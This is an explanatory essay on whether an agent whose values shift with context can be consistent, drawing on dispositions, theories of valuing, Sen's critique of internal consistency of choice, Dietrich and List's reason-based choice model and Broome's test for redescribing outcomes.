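# Can an agent whose values depend on context be consistent?

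## Valuations, dispositions and contexts

People favour different things in different circumstances. A man who wants quiet at home may seek noise on a Saturday night, and a magistrate who forgives her own children almost anything may be strict in court. Such people sometimes seem to hold contradictory values, and sometimes seem to be sensibly applying one set of values to different facts. How to distinguish these cases is a question for ethics, metaethics (the study of what values and moral judgements are) and the theory of choice, which often assumes that an agent's preferences form a single stable ordering.

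An agent makes a valuation when she favours one thing over another, or holds something to be worth pursuing, at a time and in a context. The context includes the other options, the surroundings and the agent's own state. An agent's value system consists of all her valuations and the conditions under which each is active.

A woman may be frank with friends who ask for her judgement and gentle with people who are grieving. On Monday a friend asks what she thinks of the novel he has spent four years on, and she tells him that it doesn't work. On Tuesday she visits a friend who has just lost his brother, and she says only what will comfort him. On Wednesday another friend asks her whether he could have prevented the death he is grieving, and in fact he could have.

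On Monday she favoured a hard truth over a kind evasion, and on Tuesday she seems to have favoured the reverse. If those two valuations oppose each other, she has a diachronic conflict, an opposition between valuations an agent has at different times. On Wednesday she has a synchronic conflict, an opposition between valuations an agent has at the same time. The man she is answering is a friend who wants her judgement, and he is also in mourning, so both of her tendencies bear on her reply and she cannot act fully on both.

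Most of the difficulty lies in the "if" about Monday and Tuesday. Two women could behave identically on those days even though one decided overnight that truth matters less than she thought and the other did not change her mind. They would differ in the tendencies behind their behaviour, which philosophers call dispositions.

### Triggers, responses and masks

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A glass sitting untouched in a cupboard still has a disposition to shatter when struck. The condition that activates a disposition is its trigger; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the "stimulus condition" and the response the "manifestation". The simplest analysis defines a disposition with a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

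On this analysis, an unchanging disposition can produce very different behaviour. Suppose the woman is frank in the sense that, if a friend asked for her judgement, she would give it. On Tuesday nobody asks, so she offers no judgements, but she is still just as frank. If Monday's novel had been good, the same frankness would have led her to praise it.

"She would tell a friend the truth if he asked" does not entail "she would tell a friend the truth if he asked while grieving". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* illustrates the point with a man named Tom. If Tom were a skiing instructor, he would be in great shape, but if he were a skiing instructor who always wore a robotic exoskeleton that did all the work, he would not. Lewis, an American philosopher, gave the best-known account of how both conditionals can be true. On his account, we assess each conditional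 by the possible situations most like the actual one in which its "if" clause holds, and the exoskeleton belongs only to more remote situations. Which situations count as close depends on the conversation. Among people who know that Tom owns an exoskeleton and is thinking of using it, the first conditional may be false too. Likewise, "she would tell him the truth if he asked" may be true of the woman's friend over lunch and false at his brother's funeral, even though she has not changed.

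Ordinary words for character are vague about what triggers the behaviour. "Fragile" does not specify whether the glass must break when someone strikes it, twists it or shakes it, and "frank" is similarly vague. One acquaintance who calls her frank may mean that she answers truthfully whenever a friend asks, while another may mean that she does so when the friend is in a state to hear it. Her answer on Tuesday is compatible with both readings. A soft answer on Wednesday, if the friend was not in a state to hear the truth, would count against only the first.

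Sometimes the trigger occurs but the response does not follow. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it survives being struck. On the usual view it is still fragile, and the packing masks its fragility by blocking the process that leads from blow to breakage. A fink instead removes the disposition at the moment of the trigger, like a safety device that makes a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. Either could happen to a person. If the woman is so exhausted on Monday that she murmurs something pleasant about the novel, exhaustion has masked her frankness. If the sight of a hopeful author reliably makes her stop caring about the truth until he has left the room, something closer to a fink is at work, although the author hears the same thing in both cases.

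Some philosophers think that apparent cases of masking result from careless description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is still disposed to break when struck *in the absence of packing*. This reply saves the simple analysis by making the absence of packing part of the trigger. But an unwrapped glass with exactly the same inner structure would break when struck, so two glasses that are alike in themselves would have different dispositions merely because of their surroundings. Anyone who thinks that a thing's dispositions depend only on what the thing itself is like will find that hard to accept.

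One natural description of the frank and gentle woman on Wednesday is that her gentleness threatens to mask her disposition to be frank. But her gentleness is part of her, whereas packing is external to the glass, and Handfield and Bird (2007) argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this difference matters. They ask what makes it true that someone is following one rule rather than another. They reject the suggestion that a person has a straightforward disposition to follow a rule which her own contrary dispositions mask, because at least some of those contrary dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to her. If their argument also applies to the woman, she never had a plain disposition to be frank, only a disposition to be frank with friends who are not grieving, which nothing triggers on Wednesday.

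That would remove the synchronic conflict, which seems premature. Philosophers dispute whether a thing's own lasting features can mask its dispositions. The tidier description also leaves out that on Wednesday she may hesitate, feel drawn to the honest answer, and be uneasy afterwards if she withholds it. We would not expect these reactions if the trigger for her frankness had not occurred, so they are evidence that the man's question has activated it, even if she ends up giving a gentle answer.

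### What it is to value something

The discussion so far concerns tendencies to act, but valuing something takes more than a tendency to act. People can regularly bite their nails without thinking that nail-biting is worth pursuing. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium of three papers, discusses what else valuing requires, and the three philosophers do not fully agree.

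Lewis's proposal adds a second level of desire. As Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, state it, a person values something if and only if she desires to desire it. The nail-biter has the first-order desire and would gladly be rid of it, so he does not value biting his nails. The woman values frankness if, besides often wanting to tell friends the truth, she wants to be someone who wants that. (The word "dispositional" in the symposium's title belongs to a further step. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, the reprinted version of his paper, defines a *value* as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. A person can therefore value a thing that is not a value, and fail to value one that is.)

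Michael Smith uses "valuations" more narrowly than the word is used above, for moral judgements such as "it is right that I do this", and takes them to express beliefs. But moral judgement seems to have some necessary connection with motivation, and motivation requires desire. Beliefs are distinct from desires, and no belief seems to guarantee a desire. Smith responds by making the connection defeasible, so that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. He takes from Michael Stocker a list of conditions that can break the connection, including tiredness, illness, apathy and despair. In such a state a person can see all the good there is to be done and lack the will to do it. Stocker denied that this gap shows irrationality, but Smith replied that the mind of a perfectly rational agent would be free of such interference.

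On Smith's view, then, motivation can vary with context while the valuation stays the same. If the woman is too tired on Thursday to comfort anyone, she may still value comfort just as much, though her lack of motivation makes her less than perfectly rational.

Neither proposal fits ordinary usage very well. *Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen 2006) discusses a survey in which Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder described a man called George. George believes that he ought to favour his own race and wants to be rid of his desire to treat people equally, but he still has that desire and feels guilty about his racist ones. If people used the word "values" as Lewis or Smith proposes, they would say that George values discrimination. On average they said that he values racial equality. When the contents were swapped, so that George believed in equality but wanted to discriminate and felt guilty about his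 egalitarian desires, they did not say that he values discrimination. Knobe and Roedder suggested that valuing is a cluster of belief, motivation, guilt and second-order desire, none of them necessary or sufficient alone, and that the actual goodness of the object also counts. Kauppinen thinks that the appeal to actual goodness is unnecessary. He argues that when someone's attitudes conflict, people charitably fill in the rest of his psychology so that the attitudes they share with him count as his own. If he is right, the survey is better evidence of how we interpret each other than of what valuing is.

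Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing, and their distinction cuts across these disputes. On what they call the surface-account, to value something just is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act and feel in certain ways and to give the thing weight in deliberation. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and usually causes these dispositions. Lewis's desire to desire and Smith's belief both fit the layer-account. The blog post *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) defends the surface-account, describing valuing as a "habitual posture toward the world" and rejecting the idea that it is a stored representation.

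Both accounts allow a person to keep a value while nothing is activating it. On the surface-account, she still has the disposition when nothing triggers it, just as dry sugar is still soluble. On the layer-account, the underlying state persists. So on either account, the woman can still value frankness on Tuesday even if she says nothing frank all day.

The accounts diverge when a disposition's trigger occurs but the expected response doesn't. Jahn and Beck's example is Barak, a devoted partner who becomes depressed. He stops noticing what his partner Abby needs, her good and bad news no longer moves him, and he has no energy for working through tensions. Yet he sincerely says that he values the partnership. On the surface-account he no longer does, since he has lost almost all the characteristic dispositions. The layer-account allows that he may still value it, and his sincere assertion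 is good evidence that the underlying state remains. Jahn and Beck consider the objection that depression merely masks Barak's dispositions. They reply by adopting the simple conditional analysis, on which Barak is disposed to give weight to Abby's needs *while not depressed* but lacks the unqualified disposition to give weight to them, which they take to be essential. They concede that which dispositions are characteristic of valuing a partnership is open to dispute.

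They do not choose between the two accounts, and they expect the choice to depend on what we want the concept for. A layer-account can explain a divided person more deeply, because it can posit separate states that produce her words and her conduct, but it then needs evidence that those states exist. A surface-account helps other people know what to expect of her, and under it she can less easily excuse herself by citing what she values deep down. For the woman on Wednesday, the difference is one of degree. A person can value something without having every characteristic disposition, so even on the surface-account one gentle evasion would not show that she has stopped valuing frankness, though a long run of evasions with no unease about any of them would.

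### Three changes that look alike

Suppose that the novelist comes back in the spring, and this time the woman has only kind words. This could happen in three ways, and only the third involves a change in her value system. First, he may have rewritten the book and made it good, so that she is as frank as before but now has reason to praise it. Second, the book may be as bad as ever, but his father has died, and his grief has triggered a gentleness she had all along. Third, she may have stopped caring about frankness, and so lost a disposition she had in the winter.

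A choice function (a rule that gives, for each context, the option or options the agent chooses) can separate the three explanations only if its contexts mention the quality of the book and the bereavement. The explanations differ in how she would have acted in other circumstances. If she would have criticised the book had it still been bad and nothing else different, the rewriting explains her kindness. If she would have criticised a bad book only had his father been alive, that points to gentleness triggered by the bereavement. If she would not have criticised it even then, that points to a change in her. A single wider disposition, to tell friends whatever will help them, might lead to the same choices as separate dispositions to frankness and gentleness, so these comparisons may not show which she has.

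In any case, a single reaction is weak evidence of a standing disposition. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a commentary on the philosopher David Velleman, notes that a person can find something funny on one occasion even though it is not funny by the standards of her own sense of humour. Similarly, a single kind remark about a bad novel may be a passing response that doesn't reflect a standing disposition.

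The hardest cases are those in which the agent's own state changes. Smith retells Philippa Foot's example of a man who should catch the noon train because he wants to go home. Just before noon he stops wanting to go, and the advice no longer applies. It is unclear whether to describe him as a man with new values or as the same man in a new context, since his state is part of his context. Barak's case raises the same difficulty over a longer period. If a drug lifted his depression and all his old responses to Abby returned, someone who believes in masks could say that he had valued the partnership throughout. On the surface-account, with the simple conditional analysis, he would have stopped valuing it and then started again.

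## How context changes what an agent chooses

Economists usually describe an agent's choices before they ask about her motives. They do this with a choice function, which records what she chooses in each context. In the simplest version, a context is a menu, the set of options available to her. If the function gives two options for one menu, she would be content with either.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of an agent choosing among an apple, a banana and a coconut. She takes the apple whenever there is one, and the banana if the only alternative is the coconut. A single ranking, with the apple first, then the banana, then the coconut, explains her choice from all seven possible menus, including those with only one fruit.

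The classical test of consistency requires that an agent who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Suppose she takes the apple from a bowl of three fruits, and then someone removes the coconut. She should still take the apple, because if she ranks it at least as high as everything in the full bowl, she ranks it at least as high as everything that remains.

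Economists call this requirement Chernoff's condition, property α or contraction consistency. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, describes it as the weakest of the classical conditions on choice functions and one that seems hard to reject. An agent who chooses by a fixed ranking of the options always meets the condition, but other agents can meet it too, so economists also use more demanding conditions.

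Some inconsistent choices seem simply confused. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to the brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. Switching to the mousse would have been consistent, but his switch to the brownies is odd because they were available all along.

### Sen's dinner guest

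A guest at a dinner party likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. His host offers him a small slice, a medium one and a large one, and he takes the medium one. If the host had offered only the small and medium slices, he would have taken the small one, because the medium slice would then have been the largest. He fails the contraction test in the same way as the man with the brownies, since he rejects the medium slice once the large one is removed, but nobody who knew about his manners would think him confused.

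The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used cases like this to argue that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused". On his view, we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. If we record which options each of the two men takes from which menus, but ignore what the options are, their patterns of choice are identical. So if the guest is consistent and the other man is not, something other than the pattern must make the difference. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes, but grants that economists still have pragmatic reasons for using internal consistency conditions.

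Sen's examples work in different ways. In one, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish cases like this from cases like that of the guest choosing a slice. The person invited to tea wants to avoid a certain kind of company, which we can describe without mentioning any menu. The offer of cocaine only changes her beliefs about whether this host is that kind of company. The guest cares how a slice compares with the others on offer, so we cannot state the guest's concern without mentioning the menu.

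Baccelli points out that the tea case depends on the order of the offers. If the acquaintance offered tea or cocaine on Monday and only tea on Tuesday, the visitor would presumably stay at home both times and pass the test. The guest, however, would take the small slice from the shorter menu whichever menu he saw first, because he already knows everything relevant about the cake. His case is therefore harder for defenders of the classical test.

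Baccelli also separates two claims that Sen runs together: that every formal condition on choices has exceptions, and that whether a condition applies depends on the agent's preferences. Baccelli doubts the first claim. He considers Sen's example of an ascetic who fasts when he could eat well but eats when only a meagre meal is available. Going without food counts as fasting only if he could have eaten properly. Baccelli suggests that the ascetic wants going without to be his own decision, so his basic preference is for a menu with a good meal on it that he can refuse. His choices among menus pass the contraction test. But we can find the level at which he is consistent only by asking what he wants, which supports Sen's second claim.

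### Building the norm into the test

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply to Sen that economists can keep their classical methods if they add the agent's norms to them. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the norm forbids the agent to take from that menu. For the guest, the list includes the large slice on the menu of three and the medium slice on the menu of two.

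The admissible options on a menu are those that remain after we cross out the forbidden ones, and Bossert and Suzumura require every menu to have at least one. An agent's choices pass their test if there is a single ranking such that, from each menu, she chooses exactly the admissible options that rank at least as high as every other admissible option. The guest passes because a ranking on which bigger slices are better fits both of his choices. From the menu of three, he may take the small slice or the medium one, and he takes the medium one. From the menu of two, he may take only the small one. If the list of forbidden pairs is empty, the test reduces to the classical requirement that a ranking explain all of the agent's choices.

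People can still fail this test. Suppose the host replaces the large slice with an enormous one. The guest's norm forbids the enormous slice and still leaves him the small and medium ones. If he took the medium slice last time but takes the small one now, no ranking fits both choices.

The man with the brownies could pass the test only if he had a suitable norm, perhaps one against eating brownies when there is no mousse. We would want some evidence that he had it. If we did not require evidence, any agent could pass, because an economist could always posit a norm that forbids every option the agent did not choose. Bossert and Suzumura do not restrict where a norm comes from, although they add that they are not recommending arbitrary ones.

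Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that reformulations like this strengthen Sen's argument, because an economist cannot decide which slices to cross out unless she already knows that the guest cares about manners and what he thinks good manners require. They distinguish the rationality of a person's goals, which economists generally leave alone, from structural rationality, the coherence of her choices given those goals. Sen's cases show that we cannot judge even structural rationality from choices alone. When an agent fails a test, she may be incoherent, or the economist may have misdescribed what she cares about, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

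Bossert and Suzumura agree with Bhattacharyya and colleagues on much, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues present their assessment as very different. Bossert and Suzumura describe their result as a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the classical theory. They accept that we cannot judge rationality only by the internal structure of choices, and their test requires someone to specify a norm first.

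A more practical objection to their test is that it assumes the agent never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a man who adores mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. At a party he takes the last mango from the tray, although he would never take the last pear. He cares about the norm, but he cares about mangoes more. A menu can also affect an agent's choice without any option being forbidden. Luce and Raiffa, whose examples preceded Sen's, described an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the best outcome it could have had. If some settlements are no longer possible, those shortfalls change, and she may reasonably change her decision even though no rule excluded the settlement she first chose.

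### Properties, salience and a single ranking

Dietrich and List's model can represent the mango lover because it treats politeness as one consideration that an agent weighs against others. They begin by objecting that preferences explain little about why people choose as they do. A teacher who says she didn't go into banking because she preferred teaching tells us very little. She explains more if she says that she saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo, and cared more about what teaching offered.

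Dietrich and List let a context include more than the menu of options, such as the background music, the temperature or whether the agent is drunk. This lets them describe behaviour that changes when the menu does not. In their example, a professor votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they have not. The options are "reform" and "no reform" both times, so a choice function defined only on menus cannot record both votes.

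The model describes options by their properties. Whether an option has a property can depend on the context, so Dietrich and List assign properties to pairs (x, K), where x is an option and K is a context. They distinguish three kinds:

- An option property depends only on the option. A low-fat yoghurt is low-fat in every shop.
- A context property depends only on the context. If it is a hot day, or if the shop sells luxury brands, that is equally true whichever yoghurt we consider.
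- A relational property depends on both. The same yoghurt may be the cheapest on the shelf in one shop and not in another, just as the same slice of cake may be the largest on one plate and not on another.

Whoever builds the model has to decide in advance which properties might matter to the agent. She would leave out whether an option's label has an odd number of letters, for example. She must also avoid properties so specific that each applies to only one option in one context, since with enough of those she could fit the model to any choices.

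The next part of the model is a function M, which gives the set of properties that the agent cares about in each context. Dietrich and List call the properties in M(K) "motivationally salient" in K. The agent perceives each option as a bundle of these properties and ignores the others. If P(x, K) is the set of all the listed properties that option x has in context K, then she perceives x as

P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

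which is the set of properties that x has in K and that she cares about in K.

M can vary between contexts, but it must give the same set for any two contexts with the same context properties. Someone who claims that a shopper cares about calories in one supermarket but not in another must therefore point to some difference between the supermarkets. Without this constraint, an economist could explain away any awkward choice by supposing that the agent's concerns had changed for no reason.

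Finally, the agent ranks bundles of properties the same way in every context. From each menu she chooses the options whose bundles, as she perceives them, rank at least as high as any other on the menu. The mango lover can care about both the kind of fruit and whether it is polite to take it. He ranks a mango that is rude to take above an apple that is polite to take, and that apple above a pear that is rude to take.

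### Four people and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List apply the model to four people choosing fruit at a dinner party. Each fruit is big, medium or small. Taking a fruit is polite if it is not the last of its kind in the basket, so politeness is a relational property. The only context property is that the basket contains some chocolate-covered fruit.

Bon-vivant Bonnie always takes the largest fruit she can. She cares only about size in every context, so M(K) is always {big, medium, small}. She ranks {big} above {medium} and {medium} above {small}.

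Polite Pauline cares first about not taking the last fruit of its kind, and then about size. For her, M(K) is always {big, medium, small, polite}. She ranks every bundle that includes "polite" above every bundle that does not, and otherwise ranks bigger above smaller. If every fruit in the basket is the last of its kind, she takes the largest.

Chocoholic Coco will take any fruit when there is no chocolate in the basket. M(K) is then empty, so he perceives every fruit the same way. When there is chocolate, its smell makes him hungry, so he cares about size and takes the largest fruit, as Bonnie does.

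Weak-willed William has the same ranking as Pauline. When there is no chocolate, he cares about the same properties as she does and makes the same polite choices. But the smell of chocolate makes him lose his inhibitions, so "polite" drops out of M(K) and he chooses as Bonnie would.

Suppose the basket contains two small apples and one big banana. Taking either apple is polite, because the other apple would remain, but taking the banana is not. Pauline perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}. She ranks {small, polite} above {big}, so she takes an apple and does not mind which. There is no chocolate in the basket, so William perceives the fruits the same way and also takes an apple.

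The host now adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline perceives the apples and the banana as before. The pear is the only one of its kind, so she perceives it as {small}, which she ranks lowest. She still takes an apple.

William no longer cares about politeness. Taking an apple is still polite, but he now perceives the apples and the pear only as {small} and the banana only as {big}. His ranking of bundles is the same as before and still puts {big} above {small}. That part of the ranking did not affect his choice when he also perceived the apples as polite, but now it leads him to take the banana.

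| | Cares about, without the pear | Takes | Cares about, with the pear | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | size | the banana | size | the banana |
| Pauline | size and politeness | an apple | size and politeness | an apple |
| Coco | nothing | any fruit | size | the banana |
| William | size and politeness | an apple | size | the banana |

Dietrich and List call a person's motivation context-related if she cares about a property that depends on the other fruits in the basket, as Pauline does, and context-variant if she cares about different properties in different contexts. Bonnie's motivation is neither. Coco's is only context-variant, because the one property he ever cares about is size, which doesn't depend on the other fruits. William's is both, because he cares about politeness, which does depend on them, but stops caring about it when the context changes.

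The contraction test does not separate agents whose concerns change from agents whose concerns stay the same. William fails it, since he takes the banana from the larger basket and rejects it from the smaller one. But Pauline, whose concerns never change, can fail it too. If the host removes one of the two apples from the original basket, the remaining apple and the banana are both the last of their kind, so she takes the banana and rejects an apple she would have taken from the fuller basket. Coco, whose concerns do change, always passes. He would still be willing to take from a smaller basket whatever he takes from a larger one, because if there is still chocolate the fruit is still the largest, and if there is none he will take anything. Yet no single ranking of fruits explains his choices, since he treats the apples and the banana as equally good before the pear arrives and prefers the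 banana afterwards.

The woman who is frank with her friends and gentle with the grieving could resemble either Pauline or William. She may always care about both telling the truth and whether the listener is in a state to hear it, which would make her motivation context-related. Or seeing someone in mourning may act as a fink and make her stop caring about the truth, which would make her motivation context-variant.

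The distinction also affects what we can predict. Someone who knew only how Pauline ranks apples and bananas could not predict what she would do with plums. If we know that she cares about size and politeness, we can often work it out, because she treats a small plum the same as a small apple if both are polite to take. For William we also need to know whether there is chocolate, since that is the only context property that changes what he cares about. Dietrich and List prove that such predictions are accurate if the same account of the agent's concerns carries over to the new contexts and no further context property affects those concerns. If wine also makes William stop caring about politeness, and we have only observed him sober, we will mispredict his choices when he drinks.

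### When is it a fault to change with the context?

Dietrich and List say that context-variant motivation is often involved in bounded rationality, where people rely on shortcuts and respond to irrelevant cues, while context-related motivation is often involved in more sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms. But they explicitly decline to claim that either is always so, so the distinction alone doesn't show that Pauline is rational and William is not.

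Framing effects are the best evidence against context-variant motivation. In experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that people reversed their choice between public-health programmes when the outcomes were described as lives lost instead of lives saved, even though the numbers were equivalent. One explanation is that the wording changed which properties the participants cared about. If so, it is hard to see how they could defend the change, because the wording makes no difference to who lives or dies. William is in a similar position. He presumably does not think chocolate makes manners less important, and Dietrich and List describe him as trying to behave like Pauline.

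A magistrate may be strict in court and lenient with her own children. In court she attends to the evidence and the law, and it doesn't occur to her to care whether a defendant is charming. At home she attends to her children's feelings and doesn't care about the rules of evidence. Her motivation is context-variant, and this seems to be part of being good at both roles, because a magistrate who cared about the same things in both places would be a worse judge or a worse mother.

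We could also describe the magistrate as being like Pauline, and say that in every context she cares about one relational property, whether an action suits the role she is in. That would fit her choices. Dietrich and List show that if a model with shifting concerns fits someone's choices, a model with constant concerns will fit them too, provided that we put enough properties into M. They add that the resulting set may be too large to be psychologically plausible. The magistrate may never think about her role, and may just find that different things matter to her on the bench. We should not have to invent a constant concern for her to show that she is not at fault.

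She seems to differ from William in that she could cite being in court as a good reason to ignore a defendant's charm, whereas he could not cite the smell of chocolate as a good reason to ignore his manners. The model doesn't represent this difference, because M records which properties an agent cares about in each context, not whether the agent approves of the change.

Her approval does not show that her values are good. An official may sincerely believe that being at work is a good reason to stop caring whether people suffer. His values are bad, but he may still be consistent. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' terms, the failure concerns the rationality of his goals, if it concerns rationality at all, rather than the coherence of his choices.

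Stable concerns about the context can also lead people astray. Suppose someone is choosing between job A, with 30 hours a week and a salary of £30,000, and job B, with 45 hours and a salary of £50,000. She can't decide until she hears about job C, with 32 hours and a salary of £28,000. A is better than C in both respects, while B is better only in salary, and A now looks attractive to her. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Dietrich and List suggest, as one explanation, that in every context she cares about how many of the other options each option beats in both respects. On that explanation, her motivation is context-related and as constant as Pauline's. Yet she would never take job C, and she learns nothing new about A or B by hearing of it, so it is a poor reason for choosing between them.

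They also offer a context-variant explanation, in which the appearance of C makes her care whether a job is better than C. This new concern seems no wiser than a constant one, because letting job C influence her at all is a mistake in either case.

### One ranking or several?

Whether William's preferences changed when the host added the pear depends on how we describe his choices. Dietrich and List remark that we can describe the choices in their model in two ways. In the first, William has one fixed set of preferences over options as he perceives them. He always prefers {small, polite} to {big} and {big} to {small}, and the pear changes only how he perceives the apples. In the second, the options are the fruits themselves, and he prefers an apple to the banana in one context and the banana to an apple in the other.

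These descriptions are equivalent by definition. In the model, William prefers the apple to the banana in context K if and only if the apple as he perceives it in K ranks above the banana as he perceives it in K. So two people can disagree about whether his preferences shifted but agree about every choice he would make and what he cares about in each context. They disagree only about whether an "option" is a piece of fruit or a piece of fruit as William sees it.

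We can also describe Pauline in both ways. When the host takes away an apple, we can say that she now prefers the banana to the remaining apple, or that her preferences are the same but taking the apple has become rude. Whether her preferences or William's count as fixed depends on which description we choose, so to distinguish the two of them we have to ask whether M changes.

The same ambiguity arises for Philippa Foot's man, who stops wanting to go home just before the noon train leaves. Dietrich and List allow a context to include the agent's own state, so we could say that he has always preferred to take the train when he wants to go home and to stay when he does not. His preference would then be a conditional value, a fixed valuation whose content mentions a condition. We could equally say that he preferred the train at half past eleven and preferred to stay at noon.

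Dietrich and List built their model so that the ranking never varies, even when William smells chocolate, and any change in his motivation has to appear in M. The fixed ranking is therefore not evidence that an agent has one stable set of values. If William stops caring about politeness, then in the ordinary sense he stops valuing it for the time being, even if a ranking that includes politeness still describes how he would choose once the chocolate was gone. On the layer-account of valuing, he may still value politeness while he reaches for the banana. On the surface-account, whether he does depends on whether the chocolate has removed the relevant dispositions or only masked them.

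## Whether redescribing the options removes every inconsistency

The man who chose apple pie over brownies, then switched to brownies when he heard about the mousse, can defend himself by saying that "brownies when there is mousse" and "brownies when there isn't" are different options, and that the same is true of the pie. If so, he never reversed a preference.

The dinner guest can redescribe his slices of cake in the same way. This sounds right coming from him, because taking the medium slice is rude when it is the largest and polite when it isn't, but it sounds like an excuse coming from the man with the brownies. Yet both men are redescribing their options, and anyone else could do the same, whatever they had chosen.

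### Why the defence always succeeds

We can redescribe any record of an agent's choices by replacing each option x with the pair (x, K), which means "x, in context K". Her choice of x in K becomes a choice of (x, K), so the names of the options change but her behaviour does not. Each pair (x, K) occurs only in context K.

We can give a score of 1 to every pair that she chooses and 0 to every pair that she rejects. No pair can receive both scores, because each pair occurs in only one context. She chooses something in every context, so the highest available score is always 1, and the pairs with that score are exactly the ones she chooses. A single ranking with two levels therefore explains everything she does. If she does different things on two occasions that otherwise look identical, we can include the date in the context.

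Of the five pairs for the man with the brownies, "pie without mousse" and "brownies with mousse" score 1, while "brownies without mousse", "pie with mousse" and the mousse itself score 0.

Dietrich and List give a version of this proof. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain why failing the contraction test becomes "a logical impossibility". The test compares a menu with a smaller menu contained in it. Once each option's description includes its menu, taking away the mousse replaces all the options, so no menu contains another and there is nothing to compare.

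The proof also works for someone who chooses by tossing a coin, so it can't show that anyone's values are consistent. The ranking doesn't help us predict anything either, because it leaves out every context the agent has not yet faced. And the frank and gentle woman on Wednesday is still drawn to two different answers to the same man at the same moment. Both answers belong to one context, so adding the context to their names doesn't remove the conflict, and the ranking records only which answer she gave.

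The claim that someone's choices are consistent is therefore empty until we say which differences between contexts make an option a different option. Economists who use the classical theory take a position on this whenever they list the options, usually without saying so. Dietrich and List compare the situation to Urbain Le Verrier's response when Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory. He supposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Someone who splits an option in two whenever an agent's choices conflict can similarly defend the claim that the agent is consistent indefinitely.

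Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose treating x chosen from one menu and x chosen from another as the same option unless the two cases differ in a feature that matters by the agent's own criteria. This is the classical test if no difference between menus matters, but nobody can fail it if every difference does. They add that even with this test, an economist can conclude only that, if her account of the agent's concerns is correct and complete, the agent is incoherent.

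### Broome's test

Philosophers usually discuss redescription in connection with transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a man, Maurice, who seems to violate it. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying home to visiting Rome. But given a choice between staying home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, so his preferences form a circle.

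His reasons, as Filipović (2024) reports them in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, are quite sensible. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home. But he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, and he doesn't want to be a coward. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, so he doesn't see that choice as cowardly.

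To remove the circle, we can split "home" into two outcomes, staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains. Maurice then ranks his outcomes as follows:

home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountains refused).

Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", his preferences stop being circular too.

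Broome wants to allow Maurice's redescription without allowing every redescription. On his principle, we may distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, it is a worse way to spend the week than staying at home when mountaineering isn't an option, so Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. Herb may not treat owning his Fiat shares as a different outcome depending on which other shares he turned down, because the Fiat shares will pay the same regardless.

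Broome also offers a form of the principle that lets Herb distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in a way that justifies a preference. He would then have to regard "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as equally good. But he ranks Renault and Volkswagen between them, so his preferences are circular again.

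This test gives plausible results in several earlier cases. A blunt answer hurts a grieving man more than a novelist, so the woman may count the two answers as different acts. William forgets his manners when he smells chocolate, but the smell gives him no reason to care less about politeness, so he cannot count a polite apple near chocolate as different from a polite apple elsewhere.

The verdict on the official who stops caring about suffering when he is at work is harder to accept. If being at work does not make suffering matter less, Broome's test counts relieving someone's pain at the office and relieving it at home as the same outcome. The official prefers to relieve pain at home and ignore it at the office, so he is inconsistent under the test, even though his values seemed bad but coherent. Anyone who uses the test has to judge what is worth caring about before judging whether a person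 is consistent, so some faults in that person's values will count as inconsistencies.

The test can also be hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice gives a different reason for preferring the mountains to home. If he stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had refused to climb one. Whether he may count "home" as two options depends on whether that feeling makes the week at home worse. Filipović argues that to settle this, we must first decide whether Maurice can rationally treat the two weeks differently, which the test was supposed to determine. He also asks why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't count if feeling silly does.

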